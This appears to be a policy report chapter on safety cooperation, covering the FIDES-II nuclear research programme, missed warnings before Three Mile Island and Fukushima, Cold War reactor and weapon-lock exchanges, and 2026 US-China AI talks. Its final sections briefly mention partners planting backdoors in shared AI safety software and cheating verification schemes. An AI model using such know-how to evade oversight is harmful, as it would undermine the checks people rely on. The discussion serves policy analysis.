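Menser (2023), in *With reactor gone, Halden project lives on in human factors research*, writes that nuclear researchers had to "scramble" when Halden closed. The NEA responded with the Framework for Irradiation Experiments, now in its second version, FIDES-II, which spreads the work over several reactors. Its terms are in the NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II*, which took effect in October 2022. The initial members were 28 organisations from 14 countries and the European Commission. They included regulators, laboratories, power companies and fuel manufacturers.

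Members agreed to pay about €27.1 million up to March 2027. The NRC's share is €3.84 million, or 14%, and EDF's is €2.9 million, while a Korean research institute pays only €70,000. A smaller group of members proposes each experiment and adds its own money, materials or reactor time. The governing board tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, most decisions need the support of members who together provide two-thirds of the funds. No country's members provide as much as a third, so no country can block such a decision alone.

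The group that runs an experiment owns the results jointly, and every other member may use them for its own research. Unless the board chooses another period, members must keep the results confidential until October 2031, nine years after the agreement began. Other countries in the NEA can then ask for them.

These were the four largest experiments and their timetable when the board extended the programme in 2024:

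| Experiment | What it tests | Joint funding | Planned steps in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2M, Belgium | Fuel at power high enough to start melting | €6.2 million | Report on a trial with slight melting, March 2026 |
| INCA, Czech Republic | How new fuel tubes deform under radiation | €4.2 million | Install an improved test device, December 2025 |
| HERA, United States | Heavily used fuel in a sudden power surge | €4.2 million | Fourth main test, September 2025; full report, July 2026 |
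| LOC-HBu | Heavily used fuel after a loss of cooling water | €2.9 million | Fourth test, March 2026; final report, December 2026 |

The dates are probably optimistic, judging by the Belgian experiment. Its first test in the reactor was due by summer 2023, but the 2024 timetable put the report on that test in late 2024. The main melting test will not happen before the current period ends in March 2027. Every member must approve any extension of FIDES-II in writing, so even the Korean institute could block one.

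The NEA planned to close the Halden project at the end of 2026 and release a new version of its database of past results.

FIDES-II includes some repeated tests, which the Halden contracts lacked. A reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another at Petten in the Netherlands are to test some of the same steels at the same temperature and load, so that researchers can compare the results directly. The stated purpose is to learn how different kinds of radiation affect the metal, but a large unexplained difference between the results could also reveal a mistake. The plans for checking data are less developed. The agreement calls trust in the data vital, yet in 2024 members were still discussing how to assure the data's quality. The agreement also does not guarantee that any of the results are accurate.

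### Why members keep contributing

When regulators promise to send each other existing reports, each can hold back the embarrassing ones. Joint research avoids this problem because the members agree who will own the results before the results exist. At that point nobody knows whose product will look bad, so it is easier to commit to sharing experimental results than incident reports, which concern mistakes that somebody has already made.

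Members also get far more research than they pay for. The NRC contributes 14% of the joint funds and can use the results of the whole programme. Hathaway's argument that agencies keep sharing because they want to keep receiving fits this case well, because a member that stops contributing could lose access to the shared work. FIDES-II treats a member as having left if it breaks its obligations and does not fix the breach within 60 days of a formal notice. Members of the code programmes rely on regular updates, which the NRC can stop sending. Anyone can download some of the tools that AI safety institutes use to test models, so users of those tools have no such reason to contribute.

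Contributing in kind also helps a regulator maintain expertise, which may be worth more to a small country than the software itself. A regulator that has to test a code every year must keep people who understand it, whereas it may never read a paper it receives for free. Those people can then use the code to question the calculations of their country's power companies.

Letting members pay for influence is risky because the richest members are often the companies that the regulators oversee. EDF contributes almost four times as much to FIDES-II as France's nuclear safety institute does, and contributions affect the outcome of disputed votes. Companies have good reasons to want accurate data, but they may prefer tests that could justify using fuel for longer over tests that could force them to replace it sooner. Requiring a two-thirds majority limits this influence but does not remove it.

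Joint funding is also fragile, because members' promises depend on the money being available and a FIDES-II member can leave with six months' notice. The most serious problem, though, is that members keep results from countries outside the group for nine years. This gives members a reason to pay, but a finding about how fuel fails would be useful to every country with reactors. The board can publish sooner, and probably should when a result affects plants already in operation. Unless it does, a country outside the NEA that is building its first reactor has no right to see the results even after the nine years.

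## Nuclear accident warnings and whether other countries acted on them

Experiments like those at Halden show how reactor fuel might fail, but countries can also learn from what actually goes wrong at working power stations. A minor fault in one country may be an early sign of a serious accident in another. Before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, there were foreign warnings that might have helped. The American regulator heard of the relevant warning only after the accident, while Japan's regulator knew of one beforehand but did not act on it.

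### The stuck valve at Beznau

In a pressurised water reactor, a tank called the pressuriser keeps the cooling water from boiling. It holds water with steam above it, and relief valves let steam out if the pressure rises too far. Operators normally use the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor has enough water.

On the morning of 20 August 1974, vibration shut down one of the two turbines at a reactor at Beznau in Switzerland, according to the incident reports in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (Ross, 1979). Valves that should have diverted the surplus steam stayed shut because of a wiring mistake. Maintenance staff had missed it because they tested the two halves of the circuit separately but not the connection between them. The pressure rose and two relief valves opened. One closed again after about 11 seconds, but the other had broken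 and stayed open.

The reactor shut down automatically less than a minute later. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level reading went off the top of its scale for three to five minutes, even though the reactor was losing water. An operator saw the pressure and temperature rising in the tank that collects the discharge, and a control-room display showed that the relief valve was still open. Two or three minutes after the shutdown, he closed a second valve on the same pipe and stopped the leak before any fuel overheated.

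The incident also exposed a weakness in the automatic emergency cooling, which started only if pressure and water level were both low at the same time, an arrangement called coincidence logic. While the valve was stuck open, the water level was too high to trigger the cooling. It did not start until 11 minutes after the shutdown, when the operator had already closed the valve and the level had dropped.

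On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The control room light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency cooling started, but the operators saw a high water level, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut the cooling back. The valve leaked for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

### Why the American regulator did not hear

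Engineers from Westinghouse, the American company that had designed the Beznau reactor, arrived three days after the incident to judge whether the damage made the reactor unsafe to run. They finished their report on 2 September 1974 and sent copies to colleagues in Pittsburgh. They recommended a closer analysis of the pipes, tests for hidden flaws in the valve, new test procedures, and alarms to show when each relief valve opened. They recorded the high level reading but made no recommendation about how operators should interpret it.

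The NRC, which took over American nuclear regulation in January 1975, learned about Beznau in April 1979, a few weeks after Three Mile Island. Westinghouse said it had not reported the incident because its engineers had found no safety problem likely to affect other plants. Joseph LaFleur, deputy head of the NRC's international office, told the official inquiry into Three Mile Island that the Beznau incident happened before American manufacturers had to disclose events at foreign reactors (Kelley, 1979, *Hearings Held by the President's Commission*).

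Even in 1979, NRC staff learned of the incident only while collecting data on relief valves, when Westinghouse mentioned one that had failed to close. On 15 May the staff telephoned the Swiss energy office and promised to keep what it told them confidential. In July, NRC investigator Lanning wrote in *Additional Precursor Event* (1979) that the incident could have given insight into how the level reading behaves when a relief valve sticks open. He had to ask colleagues to find out whether Westinghouse had ever reported it and which rules applied.

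The Swiss government could also have told the NRC about the Beznau incident. By 1979 the NRC had arrangements to exchange information with 17 countries, including Switzerland. It sent each of them a monthly list of American incidents, but LaFleur said they did not collect or supply comparable information in return. Some did tell the NRC about their more significant events. The Beznau incident had ended within minutes and harmed nobody, so it may not have seemed significant enough to report.

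### Would an earlier report have helped?

LaFleur doubted it. He believed that American plants would have kept coincidence logic in 1974 even if the regulator had known about Beznau.

The NRC also had a warning from a US plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the pressuriser level rose in the same misleading way. Babcock & Wilcox had made the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, so this was a closer match than Beznau. The President's Commission, the official inquiry, found that the company and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

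James Creswell, an NRC inspector, testified that he had struggled to get his concerns about Davis-Besse taken seriously. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, did not recognise Creswell's description of the agency. But Mattson said that training and procedures based on an engineering analysis called the Michelson report could have prevented the accident. A member of the NRC's advisory committee had given that analysis to the agency's staff but, for personal reasons, had not followed it up.

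Information about the Beznau incident would still have been useful. Beznau's reactor came from a different manufacturer than Davis-Besse's, so comparing the two incidents could have shown that the misleading water level was not limited to one company's design. But someone at the NRC would have had to make the comparison, and the agency had done little with the Davis-Besse incident alone.

In September 1979, five years after the incident, an NRC official named Ross sent the Beznau reports to every American plant operator "for information and use" in their own evaluations. He did not ask for a reply. By then, the NRC had ordered Westinghouse plants to change their coincidence logic independently of the Swiss evidence, though that evidence supported the order.

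Ross enclosed a Belgian report that had arrived much faster. On 8 August the NRC had telexed Belgium about a leak at the Doel plant. A Belgian research centre replied on 21 August, and Ross sent its report to American operators five weeks later. The exchange worked well once the NRC knew there was something to ask about.

### The reporting systems that followed

After Three Mile Island, the NEA set up an incident reporting system for its member countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extended it to other countries in 1983. The two agencies now run it together as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. More than 30 countries take part, including nearly all those with nuclear power stations. In each country a national coordinator, usually at the regulator, chooses which events to report and explains what caused them.

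The world has more than 400 power reactors, but in recent years countries have added fewer than 100 reports a year to the system, which holds more than 4,000. American operators alone send the NRC hundreds of reports a year, under rules that cover much smaller faults. The low international figure is partly deliberate, because coordinators are supposed to pick events that hold lessons for others. But reporting is voluntary, and a country that reports very little may have well-run plants or a reluctant coordinator. Outsiders cannot check which, because only regulators, operators and other approved users can read the full reports.

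A regulator also cannot report what operators hide from it. In 2007 a Japanese power company admitted that it had concealed an accidental chain reaction at its Shika plant for almost eight years. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) then disclosed that a similar event had happened at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1978.

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to it. WANO sends teams, mostly staff from other operators, to watch how people work at a plant for two or three weeks. The team reports its findings to the operator, but WANO does not publish them. After Fukushima, WANO decided to review each plant every four years instead of every six. It has no power to fine an operator or close a plant.

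Confidential reviews can have consequences if somebody with power over the operator sees them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's equivalent of WANO, also keeps its reviews confidential. But the insurer that American operators jointly own considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, so ignoring a bad review can cost an operator money.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996 and has more than 90 parties. They must take steps to ensure that their plants' operating experience is collected and analysed, that somebody acts on the conclusions and that important lessons reach other countries. This duty to respond is very general, since each country decides what response is adequate. Every three years the parties report on their own nuclear safety and question each other in confidential discussions. There is no penalty for a poor record. After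 Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring countries to upgrade existing plants. The United States opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Japan took part in all three systems before 2011.

### B.5.b and Fukushima

In February 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the site. Section B.5.b of the order required them to find ways to keep the fuel cool with whatever equipment was left. Operators bought portable pumps and wrote instructions for running cooling systems by hand if the electricity failed. The NRC was thinking of terrorists, but such preparations could also help after a flood.

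The NRC kept the details secret because they might have helped an attacker, but it told officials at Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) about them in confidence. NISA neither passed the measures on to TEPCO nor wrote an equivalent rule.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi's outside power supply, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had passed on the US B.5.b safety measures and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had adopted them.

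The American B.5.b measures might have helped at Fukushima, but this is uncertain. Several reactors lost power together, whereas American operators had generally planned for damage to one. Debris blocked the site, and staff worked by torchlight without most of their instruments. After the accident, NRC inspectors found that some of the American B.5.b equipment might not have survived an earthquake or flood. However, TEPCO had no manual or training for running one of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems without power, which is the kind of gap B.5.b was meant to fill. The inquiry thought that better training and equipment checks would have made the response more effective.

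Secrecy may have discouraged NISA from telling TEPCO. Under originator control, NISA would have needed the NRC's permission to give American security information to a private company. But NISA could have asked for permission, or written its own instructions without revealing where the idea came from. LaFleur had described this practice in 1979. He estimated that about 5% of the information foreign governments gave the NRC came on condition that it stayed secret, and said that the NRC could still use it to order precautions at American plants.

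Secrecy also does not fully explain why Japan had not adopted the main B.5.b requirement. The NRC published it in its regulations in March 2009, so Japan had two years to copy it before the Fukushima accident.

### A warning in the open

Japanese officials had another foreign warning that they were free to discuss. In 2007 the IAEA sent its members a draft guide on managing severe accidents, which covered earthquakes, floods and fires as well as faults that begin inside a plant. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter in the final report of the Japanese government's own inquiry into Fukushima, describes how officials handled the draft.

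In March 2007, a paper for a panel of Japanese agencies pointed out that Japan's accident measures, unlike a draft IAEA guide, covered only faults inside the plant. Japan commented on the draft the following month but did not mention this difference. A year later, another paper for the panel noted that the draft also covered accidents in used-fuel pools and finding water after an external event. Japan again sent only technical comments. The IAEA published the guide in 2009. Its members can choose whether to adopt such guides, so Japan broke no rule by leaving its measures unchanged.

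The subject came up again in October 2008, when the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that checked NISA's work, discussed accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari. One outside expert said the plans should take proper account of earthquakes. A NISA official replied that the challenges were great and the agency would tackle them in the long term. The group met only once. In January 2009 the commission's staff presented the experts' opinion that plans should include external events, but nobody at the meeting took up the point.

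The officials later gave reasons unrelated to secrecy. The commission's chairman, Atsuyuki Suzuki, said it had been busy checking existing plants against new earthquake guidelines. NISA's head, Nobuaki Terasaka, said severe accidents were extremely difficult to explain to people living near the plants. Officials had told these residents the plants were safe, and a new precaution would have suggested otherwise.

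The regulators also relied on the industry they were supposed to control. According to the National Diet of Japan's inquiry, they told operators there was no need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NISA started to consider rules on severe accidents in December 2009, and an interim report followed in April 2010, but no rule was in force when the tsunami came.

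The conflicts between members that Verdier warned about did not cause this failure. The NRC had no reason to withhold the measures and shared what it knew. The IAEA's draft also reached the right people, who noticed how it differed from Japanese practice. Both warnings reached the second level on the scale of results, at which information is shared, but no higher.

### What TEPCO did with its own warning

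It is uncertain whether TEPCO would have acted if NISA had told it about B.5.b. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, describes how the company treated a warning from its own engineers. In spring 2008, a contractor calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, whose site was only 10 metres high. The engineers began studying plans for a breakwater and a sea wall.

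In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask Japan's civil engineering society to study the tsunami question. The company would keep its existing assumption about tsunami height until the society had finished. The group manager of TEPCO's engineers saw this as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several parts of the company to work on tsunami measures, and the company rejected that too.

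TEPCO's managers had some reason to doubt the calculation, which assumed that a large tsunami earthquake could start off the Fukushima coast. Seismologists disagreed about that, and a sea wall is a large investment to base on a disputed forecast. The portable pumps and batteries called for under B.5.b would have been a cheaper precaution, and they would have been useful after almost anything that cut off the power, whether or not the forecast was right.

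### Does secrecy help?

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that operators are more candid when outsiders will not see what they write. There is good evidence that some information would not be shared otherwise. LaFleur said that certain foreign agencies were not permitted to publish some kinds of safety information. If the NRC had refused to protect it, they would not have sent it. Fear of legal action also discourages candor. The Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they could weaken its position in lawsuits. A company with that worry is unlikely to publish a frank list of its own weaknesses. The rules on air accident investigation protect witness statements for much the same reason.

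The argument against secrecy is that it also hides inaction. Okuyama explains that prosecutors uncovered the details of TEPCO's 2008 decision in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned them only through court cases between 2017 and 2019. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of its dealings with the operators until the parliamentary inquiry used its legal powers. If people living near Fukushima Daiichi had known about the 15.7-metre estimate in 2008, they could at least have asked what TEPCO intended to do about it.

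Both arguments can be right, because they concern different information. Candour requires protecting the person who reports a fault, but the regulator can still disclose what it decided to do about the report. It could announce that it had received a foreign warning about loss of cooling, considered it and chosen not to act, without naming the plant. Decisions about security measures are harder to disclose, since even the decision might reveal to an attacker where a plant is weak. In that case the regulator could explain itself to a parliamentary committee in private.

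Openness alone would not have been enough, however. The IAEA's guide was public by 2009, and nobody required Japan's regulators to explain why their measures were narrower. Agreements to exchange warnings usually set out what the sender should do and let the recipient decide how to respond. The alternative is to require action, as the NRC did in 1979 when it ordered American operators to change their coincidence logic. It sent them the Beznau reports only for information, so the operators did not have to act on them.

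The recipient of a warning could be required to respond without having to agree with it. It could promise to name an official responsible for each warning, reach a decision by a fixed date and write down the reasons. That would have been awkward for NISA, whose staff would have had to record why a Japanese plant did not need a safety measure that an American one did. Responding takes work, and a small regulator that had to answer every report would probably send stock replies, so the duty should apply only to warnings that the sender marks as serious.

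After the Fukushima accident, the National Diet of Japan's inquiry recommended a system for keeping the country's nuclear laws up to date with the latest findings from abroad. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a more independent one and changed the law so that existing reactors must meet new safety standards. The new regulator's staff also screen reports of foreign incidents and publish what they decide to do about them.

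## Safety cooperation between rivals

Most of the agreements described so far were between allies or close trading partners. Rivals also have reason to share safety research, because an accident in one country can harm the other, but each has to consider whether its help will make the other more dangerous. During the Cold War, the United States worked with the Soviet Union on the safety of power reactors and told it how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but announced few details.

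### The 1988 memorandum on reactor safety

The United States and the Soviet Union began exchanging some civilian nuclear research in 1973, mainly on fusion, fast breeder reactors and basic physics. The Soviet government was far more secretive about faults at its power stations. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods into an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. The designers promised changes but had not made them by 1986, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. The Soviet government was unlikely to tell the Americans about a fault it had not properly explained to its own operators.

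On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident, so secrecy had not saved the Soviet government from embarrassment. Western countries now had an obvious interest in the safety of Soviet reactors. Relations were improving too, as Mikhail Gorbachev was negotiating with Ronald Reagan over nuclear weapons. In August a Soviet delegation spent hours describing the accident to foreign experts in Vienna.

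The two governments signed a memorandum of cooperation on civilian reactor safety in April 1988. It created a joint committee, which divided the work among about ten groups of specialists. Their subjects included regulation, severe accidents, fire, ageing reactor vessels, operating experience, and the effects of radiation on health and the environment. Inspectors from each country also visited the other's power stations to see how their counterparts worked.

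Some of the most useful information went from the Soviet Union to the United States. Radiation gradually makes the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, and a brittle vessel could crack if cold water flooded in during an emergency. Soviet engineers had learned to restore the steel by heating it to more than 400°C for several days, which no American power company had done. American engineers studied the treatment of a reactor at Novovoronezh and reported on it in 1991. Four years later the NRC adopted a rule on how power companies could use the method.

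This comes close to the fifth level on the scale of results, a changed safety decision. The Soviet Union had treated more full-size vessels than anyone else, so its experience was hard to replace. But Belgium had treated a small reactor in 1984 and American laboratories had run their own tests, so the NRC might have written the rule anyway. The benefit to American safety was small at first, because the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan dropped its plan to use the treatment.

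The cooperation continued after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, with Russia and Ukraine taking over the Soviet side of the work. In 1992 the United States and other rich countries began paying for improvements to Soviet-designed reactors, and much of what had been an exchange between two nuclear powers became aid. American money paid for training, simulators and fire protection.

Research on the health effects of Chernobyl lasted especially long. The US National Cancer Institute worked with scientists in Belarus and Ukraine to follow about 25,000 people who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident. The researchers found that the risk of thyroid cancer rose with the dose of radioactive iodine. Neither side could easily have done this alone, since the participants lived in the former Soviet Union and much of the funding came from the United States.

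### Locks on nuclear weapons

Power reactors were a fairly easy subject, because the two sides could discuss them without revealing much about their weapons. It was harder to discuss permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly for fear that an officer or an ally might use one without the president's permission. An unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war just as easily, so American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American approach in a public speech.

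In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that one country can share a simple safety device with another by explaining the idea, whereas sharing a complex device requires close contact between experts, which can expose secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite his research on how the United States could share basic designs for early nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

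The early locks were little more than combination locks on the weapon's electrical circuits. Engineers later built them deep inside the weapon and added features that disabled it after too many wrong codes, so explaining one of these later locks properly would have meant explaining part of the weapon.

Three later American decisions help to test Ding's claim:

- **Russia.** American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. In December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads.
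- **China.** Chinese officials asked about the locks in the 1990s, but the United States declined to share them. Contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American designs.
- **Pakistan.** After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites, but not the locks themselves. Some Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon.

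This fits Ding's argument. The United States shared a simple idea with its main enemy at the height of the Cold War. Thirty years later it shared more complicated methods only with Russia, where scientists had first built close contacts.

Other factors could also explain these outcomes. The Soviet collapse made theft of Russian warheads a pressing danger, and Russia needed American money. Suspicions of Chinese spying might have stopped the United States from sharing even a simple device with China. American lawyers worried that helping Pakistan with its weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The only simple device in the four cases is also the oldest, so the effect of complexity cannot be separated from the effects of other changes after the 1960s.

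It is also unclear how much the sharing achieved. The Soviet Union developed its own controls on nuclear weapons, and its leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers. The American disclosure clearly reached the second level on the scale, where information is shared, but nobody has shown that the Soviet Union would have left its weapons without locks if the United States had disclosed nothing.

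### What Washington and Beijing announced

American and Chinese officials first held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again in September 2026, in trade talks between China and the United States. China's commerce ministry announced that the talks had included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks, also led the AI discussion, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The 1988 memorandum, by contrast, gave the work to nuclear agencies and specialists. An economic official can get a subject onto a president's agenda but is poorly suited to comparing methods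 for testing AI models.

President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government released its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages, which are only three sentences long in the American version and much the same in the Chinese one. Both accounts provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and for a bilateral channel for incidents.

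The American and Chinese texts differ in small but revealing ways. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both countries had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The American text also describes the dialogue as already established, while the Chinese text records an agreement to establish it. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. If the governments could not agree on what to call the technology, they will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

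Neither passage defines an incident or mentions exchanging research. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

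The military side of the summit looked more like a conventional agreement. The two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as a sign that the two governments wanted a more durable relationship. That is plausible, but the AI channel will need staff and procedures before it can contribute much.

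### What happened in November

Bessent was more specific about the agenda before Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would have moved the dialogue from general views on risk towards safety methods.

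Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November with different priorities for AI. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

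The main reported result was a promise about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" are vague, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a commander had made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation.

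It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. In his account in AsiaOne, Bessent does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The two governments could also count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since neither text required a meeting of specialists. Either way, the publicly known results are at the first level on the scale, plus a political promise about military use.

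Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would fit the agenda in Bessent's speech, though it may be difficult while Trump objects to regulation. The two sides could still compare how they test models without promising to make the tests compulsory.

Competition continued around the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

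### Which AI safety topics rivals could share

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tried to work out which technical safety topics are suitable for cooperation between rivals. They wanted to supplement general security checks, such as looking up a foreign colleague on a sanctions list, with questions about the research itself.

Sharing safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, because a method for making AI systems safer can also make them more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a standard example. A country might accept progress that benefits everyone but not progress that mainly helps a rival catch up.

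Cooperation could also expose sensitive information about subjects other than AI. For instance, researchers studying whether a model could attack a power grid may need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a partner could use the cooperation to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing computers provided for safety research.

Bucknall and colleagues applied these tests to four areas. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rank the areas within each pair.

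| Area | What rivals might share | Main danger | Safer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or the computers that trained it | An inspector could learn how a data centre is protected, or a partner could build in a way to cheat | Checks on facts that both sides have agreed to disclose |
| Protocols | Common definitions and good practice | A country could promote standards that favour its own companies | Methods that both sides already know |
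| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | A partner could plant a backdoor or misuse the computers | General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing what a model can do | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities could also improve it | Tests for false or biased answers |

Verification works well because it confirms a claim rather than discovering something new. If a country says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier with the model and the dataset only needs to check whether that is true. An evaluator trying to find out what data the country used would learn much more. The same principle worked under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but limited the resolution of their cameras.

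Rivals have also developed such methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. Each country could see how well the measurements worked, and the experiment helped bring a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests into force in 1990. A country is more likely to trust a checking method that its own scientists helped develop.

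Methods for verifying AI are much less mature than methods for measuring an explosion. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification are severely underdeveloped and unsuitable for language models. Other proposals would check how much computing power a country had used, but this may require detailed knowledge of chips, and the United States is trying to keep that knowledge from China. Designing verification methods in the open, with rewards for people who find flaws, would make it harder for either country to hide a way to cheat.

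Protocols are easier because the partners write down what they already know, which involves no access to models and very few secrets. The partners could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and what a report should contain. The Chinese and American governments have promised an incident channel without publishing any of these details, so agreeing on them would be the most useful place to start.

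Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation in each area but acknowledge that they do not estimate the benefits. Rivals who share only what both already know will avoid leaks but may learn very little. Joint testing of frontier models could be more valuable because each side would learn something new about the dangers. The paper therefore gives good advice on where to begin, but it cannot show that the safest topics are the most worthwhile.

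Researchers already share much of their work without any government agreement. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through research papers or open-source releases, so a Chinese scientist could still discuss a published safety method with an American colleague. An unpublished method might need a licence if it fell under one of the listed technologies. The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish their work before discussing it abroad, which suits general safety methods but not warnings about a model that is still secret.

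### The case against cooperating

Opponents of sharing safety research can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that helping a rival with safety makes matters worse. Their best argument is that an unreliable system is of limited use to a government, especially in war, where generals will hesitate to depend on software that might attack the wrong target or ignore an order. If American researchers share a solution to that problem, China can use its AI in more places and with more confidence. Locks on nuclear weapons have a similar effect, because a government that trusts its locks can safely send weapons to more bases.

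The country in the lead also has more to lose, because its experts know more and even an equal exchange of visits and papers could mainly help the other side. Ding's argument adds to this worry. The safety of a frontier model depends on training methods too complicated to explain fully in a speech, so experts would have to work closely together, and some of the most useful tests would reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model.

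A rival may also give a false picture of its own failures. The Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986 seemed frank, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted its emphasis on mistakes by the operators. They revised their view in 1992, after more evidence had come out about faults in the reactor's design. A government can mislead foreign experts more easily about software they are not allowed to inspect than about a reactor accident. A channel for reporting AI incidents could also make a crisis worse if officials used it to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

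These objections rule out a lot of cooperation. As long as the United States and China regard each other's models as possible weapons, neither should give the other its methods for drawing out cyberattack skills, or let the other's experts examine its most capable unreleased systems. The risk of leaks is clear, and neither country could be sure of getting honest information in return.

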